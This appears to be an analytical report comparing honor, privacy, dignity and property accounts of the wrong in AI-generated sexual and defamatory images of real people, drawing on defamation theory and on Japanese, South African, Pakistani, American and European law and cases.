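# Dignity, honor, privacy or property: four accounts of the wrong in AI-made images of real people

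## What is wrong with a fake picture of a real person?

AI image generators can put a real person into a scene that never happened, such as a sexual act, a bribe or an advertisement. Legal traditions widely agree that such a picture can wrong the person in it, but they disagree about what it injures. Some say it injures honor, meaning a person's standing in a community, which relatives often share. Others say it injures privacy, or dignity, the equal worth that every person has whatever their standing. A fourth view is that people own their faces and voices, so using them without permission resembles taking property. Honor, privacy, dignity and property are protected interests, meaning things a law exists to guard. A framing is an account of the wrong that names one of these interests as the thing injured. The framing affects who can sue, whether labeling the picture "AI-generated" remedies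 any of the wrong, and whether a picture that nobody else sees is a wrong at all.

### Making the picture

An image model is a program trained on a very large number of pictures, most of them with captions. Many such models work by diffusion. In training, the program learns to predict the random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's written request.

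One photograph is enough to make an AI image of a real person. If the user wants to alter the photograph, the model keeps most of it and regenerates one region, matching the surrounding light, skin tone and pose. If the user wants a new scene, another program can reduce the face to a list of numbers that distinguish it from other faces, and the model then uses those numbers to generate the scene. The model needs no more photographs of the person because it has already learned from other people's pictures how faces and bodies look from other angles. If it replaces clothes with a bare body, that body is also a guess based on other people's pictures, because the model has no information about the real one.

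The technique became widely known in 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "Deepfakes" posted videos with celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. The pseudonym became the general name. Fedorczyk explains in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* that the European Union's AI Act applies the word to AI content that resembles real people, things or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In this report, a deepfake is an image, video or recording that falsely appears to be an authentic record of a real person. Because the false appearance is part of the definition, a picture with a prominent label may fall outside it.

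A synthetic intimate image is an AI-made or AI-altered picture that shows a real person as naked, sexual or intimately exposed, whether or not it fools anyone. Fedorczyk objects to the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because it doesn't convey the lack of consent. She cites a 2023 count by the company Security Hero, which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were sexually explicit and that 99% of those showed women. The count is three years old and covers only video, but it explains why most of the law in this area began with sexual pictures.

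In this report, a likeness is a recognizable rendering of someone's face, body or voice. The depicted person is the one shown, who is usually not the person using the AI system.

### Six pictures

The following examples serve as test cases for every framing.

- Picture A: a man takes a woman's profile photograph, has a model generate a sexual scene with her face in it, and posts the result as a real photograph.
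- Picture B: the same picture, posted with a clear label saying that AI made it.
- Picture C: the same picture again, but he keeps it to himself and never shows it to anyone.
- Picture D: a photograph of a woman who wears a headscarf in public, altered to remove it.
- Picture E: a fabricated photograph of a candidate for office taking a bribe.
- Picture F: an advertisement that uses a dead actor's face, without permission from the actor or the heirs.

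Pictures A, B and C are identical, and only the man's use of them differs. Many viewers would see nothing intimate in picture D, though the woman herself may disagree. Picture E contains an accusation but no bodily exposure. Picture F need not discredit anyone, and the person it shows can no longer feel embarrassed or lose work.

### Post's three ideas of reputation

The best-known attempt to sort out injuries of this kind is much older than AI-made images. In 1986 the American legal scholar Robert Post published *The Social Foundations of Defamation Law*, an article about why the state protects reputation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, defamation means publishing a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Post argued that the courts had never settled what a reputation is. He found that the case law mixed together three ideas of reputation,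 as property, as honor and as dignity, and that each makes sense in a different kind of society.

Treating reputation as property assumes a market society, in which people meet mainly as buyers, sellers and employers. A good name is the product of work, like a business that someone has built up. Mitnick (2009), in *Procedural Due Process and Reputational Harm*, calls this idea essentially Lockean, after the philosopher John Locke's argument that people own their labor and what they make with it. On this account, the victim of a fake picture loses market value, which money can replace. This applies straightforwardly to a teacher who loses her job because of picture A.

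Some of the law fits the property idea well. Companies can sue for defamation, as Ardia (2010) notes in *Reputation in a Networked World*, although a company has no feelings or human worth to injure. But common-law courts also traditionally presumed damage without proof of loss, which is strange if the injury is only financial. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court cut back that presumption for matters of public concern, but it still counted humiliation and mental anguish, which have no market price, among the injuries that deserve compensation.

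Honor belongs to a society of fixed ranks and roles. Mitnick's examples are ancient Athens, feudal Europe and the United States before the Civil War, where the law assigned people to privileged and subordinate positions. Honor of this sort comes with a position, usually by birth, and is not earned. The injury is the loss of a claim to be treated as that position requires. Money is a poor remedy because no market sets a price for that loss. A better remedy is public vindication in front of the people whose opinion counts, through a retraction, the punishment of the offender or, in some periods, a duel. Ardia quotes a literary historian's observation that Renaissance gentlemen disdained the civil courts in almost any matter of honor.

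Arbel (2024), in *A Social Status Theory of Defamation Law*, considers Post's version of honor largely obsolete in modern America. That seems right for inherited rank, but less clearly so for honor in the wider sense, tied to family and expected conduct. According to Oster (2020), in *Theories of reputation*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice expressly appealed to a "woman's honour" as late as 1963, in a case involving a television presenter.

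Post's third idea, dignity, is the least obvious. It presupposes a community held together by what he called rules of civility, the everyday forms by which people show one another respect. Post took from the sociologist Erving Goffman the idea that a person's sense of self depends on being treated this way, because others have to "complete the picture of him" (Goffman's words). A defamer who breaks the rules treats the victim as an outsider, and so harms the victim's interest in "being included within the forms of social respect", a phrase Ardia quotes from Post. A court restores the victim's dignity by declaring with authority that the victim deserved better, and the amount of money awarded arguably doesn't matter. The judgment also benefits the community by reaffirming its rules.

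Dignity in Post's sense depends on how others behave and can suffer real damage. It differs from dignity as equal worth, which Oster traces through German law back to Immanuel Kant. People have this second kind because they are human, and they cannot earn, lose or sell it. Mitnick calls Post's appeal to the community "a long way around" to the conclusion that defamation degrades a human being. From here on, "dignity" means equal worth unless the text names Post.

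Ardia objects that relying on the community's judgment requires a fairly uniform community with shared rules, and that a court in a mixed society must decide whose rules to enforce. This objection is especially relevant to picture D, because people disagree about whether a bare head exposes anything. Arbel gives an example of a court deciding badly. In 1888 a Louisiana court ruled for a white man whom the defendant had described as black, reasoning that local prejudice made the description harmful. A court would run a similar risk if it measured the injury in picture A by how much the neighbors now look down on the woman, because it would be accepting their view of female sexuality without question.

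The contrast over remedies survives today. Oster reports that German courts prefer injunctions, corrections and a right of reply, and award money for injured honor only in narrow circumstances, while damages are the primary remedy in England and the United States. He attributes this only partly to theories of reputation. American courts also distrust compulsory replies on free-speech grounds, and in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a law that forced newspapers to print them.

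### Why pictures require privacy as well

Post's three ideas all concern reputation, which depends on what other people believe about someone. But a picture can harm someone without changing those beliefs. Suppose a man posts a genuine nude photograph of his former partner. Because the photograph is genuine, truth would normally defeat a defamation claim in English law. Even if her friends think no less of her and her employer doesn't care, she has lost control over who sees her body.

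Lawyers usually treat this loss as a matter of privacy. Oster writes that defamation concerns false or unprovable statements, while privacy includes a right to limit the circulation of true information about oneself, such as photographs. In a 1971 libel case that Mitnick discusses, Justice William Brennan also distinguished the wish to keep a good name from the wish to keep "a certain privacy around his personality". Post turned to privacy in a companion article in 1989, where he again relied on rules of civility, which he thought could exist only where social life is dense enough to sustain them.

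The remedy differs as well. A correction can repair much of the damage from picture E, because voters can learn from it that the bribe never happened. It does much less for the woman in picture A, because it can't undo the fact that people have seen the picture. She most needs the picture removed.

Synthetic intimate images fit awkwardly on either side of Oster's line. They are false as records, which points toward defamation, but viewers look at them much as they would look at real ones. The label in picture B removes the false claim, so the defamation case weakens or collapses, but the sexual display remains. Whether privacy can cover a display that reveals no true fact is disputed, and the question does not arise in an analysis limited to reputation.

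### Five tests

Five questions bring out the differences between the framings, and the six pictures make the answers concrete.

A fake picture generally has to deceive viewers to injure someone's reputation, since viewers who know that picture E is fake have no new reason to distrust the candidate. Arbel cites *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), about a magazine parody that showed a well-known minister in a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The parody was degrading but not defamatory, because readers did not take it as a statement of fact. German insult law does not always require a falsehood. Oster mentions the textbook example of a wedding guest who tells true but salacious stories about the bride or groom, and who may be liable because of the manner or the occasion. Pictures A and B differ on whether they deceive.

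Picture C raises the question of whether anyone else must see a picture for it to wrong the person shown. Common-law defamation requires communication to a third person, which makes sense if reputation exists only in other people's minds. The German offense of insult covers even words addressed only to the victim, and German scholars say that it protects "inner honour", roughly self-esteem. Arbel argues against Post that some of the worst humiliations happen in private, so a law that really served dignity would not require publication. Post's answer was that a private insult is uncertain in meaning because it may reflect on the speaker rather than the target. Neither position quite fits picture C, because an insult has a recipient and the woman in picture C does not know that the picture exists.

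The accounts also differ on who may complain. Honor often belongs to a family, so a father or husband might claim an injury from picture D even if the woman wanted no case. Oster argues that neither dignity nor property supports such a claim, because both begin with the individual, and American defamation law likewise rejects claims by relatives whom the statement harms only indirectly. Post's version of dignity gives the wider community its own stake, but that supports public enforcement more than a relative's lawsuit.

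A property right can normally be sold, unlike a right based on Kantian dignity, and the buyer then controls later uses, perhaps against the wishes of the person shown. Reputation is an unusual kind of property. Arbel observes that a divorce court can divide the cash value of a spouse's professional goodwill but cannot order the public to divide its esteem between the partners. A face is easier to trade, because an advertiser can pay for permission to use it. The property account of fake pictures therefore concerns the likeness itself rather than the market reputation that Post had in mind.

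The last test is whether the right survives the person's death. English and American defamation law does not protect the dead. Oster thinks the property account explains this, since a dead person can own nothing. Arbel draws the opposite conclusion: claims over stolen or damaged property pass to the estate, so if reputation were property, claims over reputation should pass too. Arbel's argument is stronger, because property can ordinarily be inherited. Germany protects the dead on the ground of dignity, and relatives can obtain an injunction, but not damages, against an attack that debases or vilifies the person who died. If picture F is a tasteful advertisement with the actor's face, it would probably not meet that threshold, and the heirs would need a right in the likeness itself to stop it.

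## Is the wrong an injury to honor?

Relatives have their clearest claim under the honor account, because a family can share its standing. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers described honor as a person's worth both in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society. A person's claim to a certain standing succeeds only if others accept it, and they can withdraw that acceptance even if the person has done nothing wrong. The woman in picture A did not take part in any sexual scene, but if her neighbors stop visiting and her sister's engagement falls through, both women have lost honor. On this account, the man wronged them both by causing that loss.

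Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026) describes in detail how a family shares honor. Chayn, a nonprofit that supports survivors of abuse, interviewed 64 people in Pakistan and its diaspora, including 32 survivors of image-based abuse. Participants described fathers who could no longer work after a daughter's picture circulated, sisters who lost their marriage prospects and mothers whom the community shunned. One participant said that intimacy includes "the face your family has kept to the people around them". The interviews show that people who aren't in the pictures can suffer these losses too, although they can't show how common the losses are.

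### From Roman insult to crimes against honor

In Roman law, *iniuria* was the wrong of deliberately treating a person with contempt. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, set fixed fines for minor assaults. According to one ancient story, a rich man named Lucius Veratius amused himself by slapping strangers while a slave followed and paid each victim the statutory 25 coins. The magistrates replaced the fixed fines with a lawsuit in which the court chose a sum to fit the insult, and they extended it to public abuse, attacks on a woman's chastity and acts meant to bring someone into disrepute.

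Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, divided these wrongs into injuries to the body, to *dignitas* and to reputation. His example of an injury to dignitas was luring away the attendant who accompanied a respectable woman in public. Dignitas here meant the regard due to someone in her position, not the equal worth of every human being. Ulpian also thought a man who accosted a young woman did less wrong if she was dressed as a slave, and much less if she was dressed as a prostitute.

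Roman law explicitly recognized that an insult could also wrong the victim's family. The jurist Gaius explained that an insult to a married daughter could give rise to three legal actions, one each for her, her father and her husband. A wife had no action for an insult to her husband, because the jurists held that husbands should defend their wives and not the reverse.

Truth was an uncertain defense in this scheme. The jurist Paul wrote that a court should not condemn someone for exposing a guilty person, since people ought to know about wrongdoing. Several later legal systems narrowed this into a rule that truth excuses the speaker only when the public benefits from hearing it. Israel has a version of the rule, according to a summary by the law firm Kelly Warner Law. English criminal libel, which developed separately, was harsher. In 1605 the court of Star Chamber held that truth was no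 defense, because a libel against one man "incites all those of the same family, kindred, or society to revenge". The judges were trying to prevent feuds, which a true accusation could start just as easily.

The same reasoning explains why modern insult laws often punish true statements, while common-law defamation requires a falsehood. If the law protects a claim to respectful treatment, a true statement can violate that claim. A man who mails his neighbor's decades-old criminal record to everyone on the street tells the truth, but he lowers the neighbor's standing without serving any purpose the others share. Arbel gives the example of calling a man a coward, which dishonors him whether or not he is one.

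### Japan: defamation as the available tool

Article 230 of Japan's Penal Code punishes anyone who defames another person by alleging facts in public, "regardless of whether such facts are true or false". The maximum penalty is three years' imprisonment or a fine of 500,000 yen. The article protects *meiyo*, which means both honor and reputation. A 1947 amendment added a defense for true statements on matters of public interest, made solely for the public benefit. Article 231 punishes public insults that allege no fact, and in 2022 parliament raised the maximum penalty for them from 30 days' detention to a year's imprisonment. In civil cases, a court may order a defamer to take steps to restore the victim's reputation. The Supreme Court held in 1956 that these can include a published apology, which is the kind of public vindication that an honor account recommends.

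Japanese police have used Article 230 against people who make sexual deepfakes. The South China Morning Post's *Celebrity deepfake porn cases in Japan point to rise in sex-related cybercrime* describes the arrest of three men in 2020 for putting the faces of actresses and singers on pornographic performers and selling access to the footage. In a 2026 case that Tokyo Weekender describes, prosecutors charged defamation for a victim in her forties and used the child pornography law for underage victims.

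These charges are weak evidence that Japanese prosecutors see the wrong as an injury to honor. The Star's *Japan grapples with deepfake pornography, with laws yet to catch up* (2025) reports that Japan has no law specifically against deepfake pornography, so police rely on existing offenses. One is obscenity, which protects public morals and does not treat the depicted woman as the injured party. Jiji Press's *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities* (2026) reports that police suspected a man of selling access to at least 2,200 fake images for about 11 million yen, and arrested him for posting 14 obscene ones. Prosecutors need a complaint from the woman to charge defamation but not obscenity. Defamation also requires an alleged fact, which is hard to establish when the seller advertises the pictures as fakes.

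### South Africa: dignitas and fama

South Africa inherited the Roman action through the Dutch law of the Cape colony, and its courts still use Ulpian's headings. A claim for injured *fama*, or reputation, is a defamation claim and requires publication to a third person. *Dignitas* has come to mean a person's own sense of worth, and it also covers privacy. A claim for injured dignitas doesn't require publication, so an insulting message that only the victim reads can support one, provided a reasonable person would also have felt insulted.

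The definitions come from case law. In *Khumalo v Holomisa* (2002), the Constitutional Court defined defamation as the wrongful and intentional publication of a defamatory statement about the plaintiff, without mentioning falsity. A defendant who relies on truth must also show that publication was for the public benefit.

*Le Roux v Dey* (2011) tested the division with a doctored picture. A schoolboy had pasted the faces of his principal and deputy principal onto a photograph of two naked men in a sexual pose, with the school badge covering their genitals. The picture spread by phone, and another pupil put it on a school noticeboard. The deputy principal sued three pupils for injury to his reputation and his dignity. Most of the Constitutional Court's judges held that the picture was defamatory because it associated him with an indecent situation, even though it was a crude composite. They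 reduced his damages to 25,000 rand and ordered the boys to apologize. Justices Johan Froneman and Edwin Cameron thought that depicting a man as gay cannot count as defamation under a constitution that forbids discrimination against gay people, but they would still have found for him because the picture injured his dignitas.

South African law, meanwhile, no longer protects much of the family's interest in honor. A wronged spouse could once use a form of the old action to sue the third party in an adulterous affair, but the Constitutional Court confirmed the end of that claim in 2015.

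### Pakistan: dignity and modesty

Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA) has one offense against "dignity" and another against "modesty", but these names poorly describe what the offenses cover. According to the text in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Section 20, on dignity, applies to anyone who intentionally and publicly transmits information that they know is false and that "intimidates or harms the reputation or privacy" of another person. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of one million rupees. The wording does not mention equal worth, and the first harm it lists after intimidation is loss of reputation.

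Section 21, on modesty, does not require falsehood. The text in CYRILLA covers publicly transmitting material that "superimposes" a photograph of someone's face on a sexually explicit picture or video. It also covers genuine sexual pictures. The offender must intend to harm the person or their reputation, take revenge, create hatred or blackmail. The maximum prison term rises to five years. Pakistan's Penal Code, which British India's legislature enacted in 1860, already punished insults to a woman's modesty. The code's defamation section also covers statements about the dead that are meant to be "hurtful to the feelings of his family or other near relatives".

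Picture A fits section 21 fairly well if the man acted out of malice, though a defense lawyer might argue that a wholly generated scene superimposes nothing. Picture C falls outside both sections because the man never shows it publicly. Picture D is not sexually explicit, so only section 20 could apply. A lawyer whom Chayn interviewed pointed out that the courts have not defined "sexually explicit" for section 21, and that section 20, oddly, covers a fabricated picture of a woman but not a genuine one that does her the same damage. A senior cybercrime official told the same researchers that in an honor culture "even normal things can become a scandal". An honor account gives no reason to protect the woman only from fabricated pictures.

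In 2022 the Islamabad High Court struck the words "or harms the reputation" from Section 20, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The court reasoned that jailing people to protect reputations has a "chilling effect" on speech, according to the free-expression network IFEX, which quotes the ruling. The deletion makes the provision ungrammatical because its reference to privacy no longer has a verb.

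### When a false picture leads to violence

In November 2023, a photograph that appeared to show an 18-year-old woman with a man spread online in Kohistan, a remote district of northern Pakistan. Authorities said her father and uncle then shot her dead. The BBC's *Pakistan: Woman killed after being seen with man in viral photo* (2023) reported that police suspected the picture was doctored. Khan's *Police say viral pictures of Kohistan girl killed for honour were 'fake'* (2023) added that it had appeared on fake social media accounts. Police believed someone had altered a picture of another couple, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by W24 (2023).

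The accounts conflict on who ordered the killing. The BBC initially reported that elders of a *jirga*, a tribal council, had ordered it, but the police officer quoted by Al Jazeera said there was no basis for that claim. The picture also endangered the man in it, whom police took into protective custody. A second young woman received death threats over another doctored picture, and police protected her until she told a court that she was safe at home.

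A false picture could have this effect for two possible reasons. The relatives may have believed it, in which case a fast and credible correction might have saved her. Or they may have thought that the family was disgraced once people were talking, whatever she had done. The BBC describes a local custom in which the allegation itself brings dishonor, which favors the second explanation. But the police announced that the picture was fake only after her death, so the case cannot show whether an earlier correction would have saved her. There is some evidence from an earlier case in Kohistan, where relatives and neighbors saw a wedding video of women singing and clapping in 2011. A man danced in the same video but never appeared in the same shot as the women. Three of the women were killed, and four men were killed in the feud that followed. A correction could not have helped the women, because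 the video was genuine and showed nothing sexual.

Denying that a picture is real may do little for a woman, even if she can expect no violence. In Egypt, 17-year-old Basant Khaled took her own life around the start of 2022 after doctored sexual pictures of her circulated. She left a letter asking her mother to believe that the girl in them was someone else. A court can later declare such a picture false, but a woman's honor depends on how the people around her act in the first days.

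Prokerala's *Deeply entrenched patriarchal mindset fuels 'honour killings' in Pakistan* (2026) cites police figures of at least 470 "honor" killings in Pakistan in 2025, and rights groups think the real number is higher. The figures do not separate out killings that began with a picture, real or fake, so it is hard to say how often this happens. The Kohistan case shows that the danger is real, and AI tools now let anyone with a person's profile photograph make a far more convincing image than the one that circulated there.

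### Arbel's alternative: status

Arbel regards Post's version of honor as largely obsolete but concedes in a note that parts of it survive as what sociologists call status. For him, reputation measures how desirable someone is to do business with, while status measures how desirable they are to associate with. A leading surgeon has a good reputation, while a president has high status. People gain and lose status in what Arbel calls status games, in which each community has its own rules about what raises or lowers a person.

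Arbel argues that American defamation law makes most sense as protection for status that people have earned legitimately. This explains why a statement must reach a third person, and why plaintiffs need not prove that they felt offended or lost money. He adds that a court can't be neutral about the competition for status in which the plaintiff was harmed. When a plaintiff wins, the judgment confirms that the allegation would lower a person's status, and others learn that they can safely invest in that kind of status. A judge should therefore decide whether the competition deserves support before asking how much the plaintiff lost.

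Sexual slander is one of Arbel's main examples. American law long presumed harm when someone called a woman unchaste, and the defendant could not rebut the presumption. The rule dates from the nineteenth century, when women were entering paid work and the norm of chastity was weakening, rather than the eighteenth, when chastity was a central concern in England. Arbel hypothesizes that lawmakers were trying to preserve a threatened status game. The timing is suggestive, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that more women were suing and judges wanted to help them. Arbel rejects the later reform that extended the rule to men, and says the law should stop treating sexual freedom as a disgrace for anyone.

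This argument has an uncomfortable result for picture A. If the woman sues because the picture makes her look promiscuous, Arbel would have the court reject that claim, since a victory would confirm that promiscuity degrades women. She would lose so that other people's attitudes could change. But Arbel is writing only about defamation, and his theory doesn't stop her from suing over the sexual display itself. The two South African justices took a similar approach when they refused to treat homosexuality as a disgrace but still let the deputy principal recover, because their law also protected a second interest.

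### Whom honor serves

The first objection to the honor framing is that it demands certain conduct of women. Ulpian graded the wrong by the victim's clothes, and Chayn's participants described something similar among their friends. One said that a woman whose picture leaked got sympathy if she seemed devout, but that if she wore a dress or had been kissing someone, people thought she "deserved it". A law that measures injury by lost honor gives women who had already broken the code much less than women who followed it. A sex worker in picture A might get nothing, though the man did the same thing to her.

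Honor also gives relatives a reason to take control. Survivors told Chayn of parents who ended their education, took away their phones or arranged a quick marriage to contain the shame. Some mothers paid blackmailers quietly because they thought a police complaint would damage the family more. A woman's interests can therefore conflict with her relatives' interests when she needs help, and a legal claim that belongs to the family would let the relatives decide whether to bring it.

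Powerful people can also use honor laws against critics. The Clooney Foundation for Justice's *Pakistan PECA Report* (2023) found that the government kept using PECA's defamation provision against journalists after the 2022 ruling. One journalist had to go to court to end a private complainant's case accusing him of defaming state institutions, which the act does not protect. *Criminal Defamation Laws In Pakistan And Their Use To Silence Victims* describes men accused of sexual abuse who respond by filing criminal complaints against their accusers, sometimes under sections 20 and 21. A minister defended PECA by saying that online harassment was driving women to suicide, according to the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan's *Rethinking PECA* (2022). Within months of the act's passage, a student at the University of Sindh died after a man blackmailed her with her pictures. South Africa avoided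 part of this problem by abolishing the crime of defamation in 2024 while keeping the civil claims.

Defenders of the honor account can reply that the loss is real whatever one thinks of the norm. A woman whose family pulls her out of university has lost her education, even if honor is an illusion. In Arab News' *Deepfakes weaponized to target Pakistan’s women leaders*, Sadaf Khan of the nonprofit Media Matters for Democracy says that after a deepfake "the honor of the entire family is lost" and that this can put the woman in danger. Anyone assessing that danger has to understand the local honor code, even if only to protect her from it. This reply supports police protection, urgent removal of the images and compensation for a lost job. It gives weaker support to damages for lost marriage prospects, because a court would have to put a price on purity.

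The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave a more ambitious reply in *The Honor Code* (2010), which studied the end of dueling in Britain, of footbinding in China and of the Atlantic slave trade. The moral arguments against each practice were familiar long before it ended, and Appiah argued that the change came when people began to see the practice as dishonorable. Chinese reformers, for instance, persuaded educated families that footbinding made their country look contemptible abroad. Appiah proposed using honor in the same way against honor killing in Pakistan, so that a man who murders his daughter would be seen as disgracing his family. He did not think people could give up caring about honor, because the wish for respect runs too deep.

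Appiah's examples are all campaigns that succeeded, so they don't show how often such campaigns fail. A woman whose picture is circulating today also can't wait for a campaign to succeed. But some families already behave as Appiah hoped. A survivor in Lahore told Chayn that a blackmailer had sent a manipulated image of her to her brother, evidently expecting him to punish her. Her brother listened to her, told her to file a complaint and promised to stand with her.

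A Karachi court dealt with a similar tactic in March 2026. Dawn's *Karachi man handed prison sentence for sending woman’s sexually explicit videos* (2026) reports that a man posted a woman's videos in her in-laws' WhatsApp group after she refused to continue a relationship. The newspaper does not describe the videos as fakes. He chose that audience because of how honor would make them react. The magistrate convicted him under sections 20, 21 and 24 (cyberstalking) of PECA and sentenced him to three years on each count, to run concurrently. But the magistrate explained the wrong mainly in terms of the woman's refusal and lack of consent. Chayn's participants likewise said that a picture's harmfulness depended on whether the woman had agreed to share it. They described the damage in terms of honor, but they objected to someone else making a decision that was theirs to make.

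## Can a picture invade privacy if it reveals nothing true?

The women Chayn interviewed objected that someone else had decided who would see them. Privacy is the obvious name for that complaint, but lawyers have usually understood an invasion of privacy as learning or publishing a true fact that another person had kept back. A viewer of the AI-made Picture A learns nothing about the woman that her profile photograph did not already show.

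### The American privacy torts

American privacy law began partly as a reaction to cameras. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) describes how Kodak's portable camera let amateurs photograph strangers without asking, while a growing press printed their pictures. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded with an article, *The Right to Privacy*. Courts gradually accepted such a right, and in 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted the cases into four torts, or civil wrongs: intrusion, public disclosure of private facts, false light and appropriation.

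Intrusion means prying into someone's private space or affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. In *Hamberger v. Eastman*, New Hampshire's Supreme Court upheld a claim against a landlord who had spied on a married couple in their bedroom. The man who made picture A copied a photograph from a profile page and worked on his own computer, so he didn't pry into anything. In *Sexual Privacy* (2019), the law professor Danielle Citron concludes that the tort doesn't apply to deepfake sex videos, because it concerns physical spaces that people recognize as private. Intrusion doesn't require publication, so it would otherwise suit picture C, but it fails there for the same reason.

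The tort of public disclosure applies when someone publishes private information of no news value and the publication would highly offend a reasonable person. A genuine nude photograph easily qualifies. The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw, quoted in Keren-Paz's *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (2025), noticed that the tort can produce an odd result when the image is fake. If someone puts a woman's face into an existing sex video, the private body on display belongs to the performer. The performer might have a claim, while the woman whom everyone recognizes might not. If an AI model generates the whole body, nobody has a public disclosure claim.

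False light, the tort of recklessly giving the public a harmful and false impression of someone, is the closest match for picture A. Unlike defamation, it requires only a falsehood of this kind, not damage to reputation. The label therefore weakens the claim over picture B, and picture C gives no one a false impression. Some states don't recognize the tort.

Appropriation has the broadest wording. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, applies it to anyone who "appropriates to his own use or benefit the name or likeness of another". Read literally, this might cover all three pictures, since it doesn't require a lie, a private fact or an audience. But many courts now require a commercial use, as Goodyear and Citron note, and the man earns nothing from his pictures. Appropriation also developed into the right of publicity, which lawyers often treat as a form of property.

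In 2024, a 14-year-old girl sued a classmate in New Jersey over an intimate fake. Keren-Paz believes this was the first such civil suit in America. Besides statutory claims, the girl's lawyers relied on disclosure and intrusion, the two torts that critics think fit such cases worst, and left out false light and defamation. This choice suggests that they saw her injury more as exposure than as a lie, though lawyers also choose claims for tactical reasons.

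### Citron's sexual privacy

Citron wants the law to recognize sexual privacy as a distinct interest. She defines it as the social norms that govern access to people's intimate lives and information about them, including each person's decisions about who sees their body. She concedes that a deepfake sex video doesn't show the victim's real body, but argues that such videos are wrong because they "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities". The maker invents a sexual identity for a woman and shows it to others without her consent.

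One of Citron's examples is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who had written about corruption in Hindu nationalist politics. Thousands of people shared a two-minute fake sex video with her face in it, and others circulated her address and phone number. Ayyub could tell that the body wasn't hers, but she still went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and afterwards she censored what she posted. Another is Noelle Martin, an Australian student. Strangers had edited her social media photographs into pornography, and when she asked one site's operator to delete a fake video, he said he would if she sent him real nude photographs.

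On Citron's account, pictures A and B both wrong the woman, because a label doesn't restore her choice. Picture C fits this account less easily, because the man doesn't exhibit anything.

Some feminist scholars told Citron that special protection for nudity implies that women should be ashamed of their bodies. She replied that the law would protect a decision and not modesty. This gives her account an advantage over the honor account. A woman who sells nude photographs of herself could object to picture A on the same grounds as a woman who has never undressed for a camera, because neither agreed to it.

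It is less clear that Citron is still describing privacy. A fake gives nobody access to the woman's body or information about it, so Citron's argument depends on the word "identity". A right to author one's own sexual identity might fit better under dignity or ownership. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, argues that reasons for regulating records don't necessarily justify regulating depictions. Sobel observes that the typical deepfake statute bans material that neither discloses true facts nor asserts false ones, which is more than modern privacy or defamation doctrine can justify. He thinks these statutes address a separate wrong, the outrageous use of images as such. This matters in the United States because a ban on outrageous expression is much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing someone's secrets.

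### Nissenbaum's contextual integrity

In 1998 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum suggested another approach, arguing that each social setting has its own norms about what information may be shared and with whom. For example, a doctor may not tell a patient's employer what the patient said. Moving information out of its proper setting violates what she called contextual integrity, even if the information was never secret. She was writing about "privacy in public", which she thought earlier theories had neglected because they assumed that people gave up their claims over anything they had shown openly.

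Her theory answers the man's most likely excuse, that the woman had posted the photograph herself. She posted it so that friends and colleagues could recognize her, and he used it for pornography. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving ‘Souls’?*, finds similar reasoning in some English cases. In *Hussain v Rahman* (2024), a Muslim woman had posted pictures of her university life on social media, with privacy settings that occasionally lapsed. The judge held that looking at the pictures did not breach her privacy but that sending the same pictures to her father did, although her claim failed when the judge weighed it against competing interests.

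Contextual integrity is less good at explaining why picture A is so serious. The man moved only the woman's face, and most of the harm comes from the body he added. If he had shown her riding a dragon instead, he would have taken her photograph just as far from its original setting, but few people would call that a grave invasion of privacy. A defender of Nissenbaum can say that the norms of a profile page tolerate a silly joke but not pornography. That is probably true, but then the norm against sexual use explains why the picture is so serious, and the movement of information adds little to the explanation.

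### Private life under Article 8

In Europe, the falsity of a picture is much less of an obstacle to a privacy claim. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private and family life, which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to include psychological integrity, identity, reputation and a person's image. In *Reklos v Greece* (2009), the court found a violation where a photographer had taken and kept pictures of a newborn baby in a neonatal unit without the parents' permission. It called a person's image "one of the chief attributes of his or her personality" and said that the right to protect it presupposes control over its use. This reasoning is close to the personality rights of civil-law countries.

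English judges apply Article 8 through a tort called misuse of private information. A judge first decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and then weighs the claim against the defendant's freedom of expression. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a case about a book by a singer's former friend, the Court of Appeal held that the issue is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false".

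Two later cases illustrate this. In *P v Quigley* (2008), the defendant threatened to publish online a novella that placed a thinly disguised couple in invented sexual scenes. The novella was a written equivalent of picture A, and the court granted an injunction. In *Cooper v Turrell* (2011), the defendant wrongly announced that a chief executive had a brain tumor. To correct the story, the executive had to tell his board and clients private facts about his actual health.

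Moosavian argues that the same protection must logically extend to deepfakes. Judges already regard photographs as more intrusive than written accounts, and viewers are more likely to believe them. No deepfake case had reached the English courts when she wrote. It is uncertain how far judges will follow *Reklos*, because they have repeatedly denied that English law gives people a general right to their own image. If they do, just making and storing picture C could engage Article 8. If they don't, the woman will need to show that the picture concerns something private, which is easy for a sexual scene but difficult for most other fakes.

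### A real image or a real person

Keren-Paz, writing in the *Journal of Tort Law*, gives a theory of why truth should not matter. The word "fake" conflates two questions, whether the image is real and whether the person in it is real. An image may be an authentic photograph, a fabrication that passes for one, or an evident fake such as a cartoon. The person may be real or fictional, and identifiable or not. A cartoon of a naked president is an evident fake that depicts a real, identifiable person. A stolen photograph of unidentifiable genitals is a real image of a real person.

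For Keren-Paz, liability depends mainly on whether the picture appears to show a particular real person. A sexual picture of an invented woman wrongs nobody in particular, so nobody should be able to sue over it, however realistic it looks. But if viewers reasonably mistake the invented woman for a real one who looks like her, the real woman should have a claim, even if the maker never had her in mind. This could matter for image models, which may produce such a resemblance by chance.

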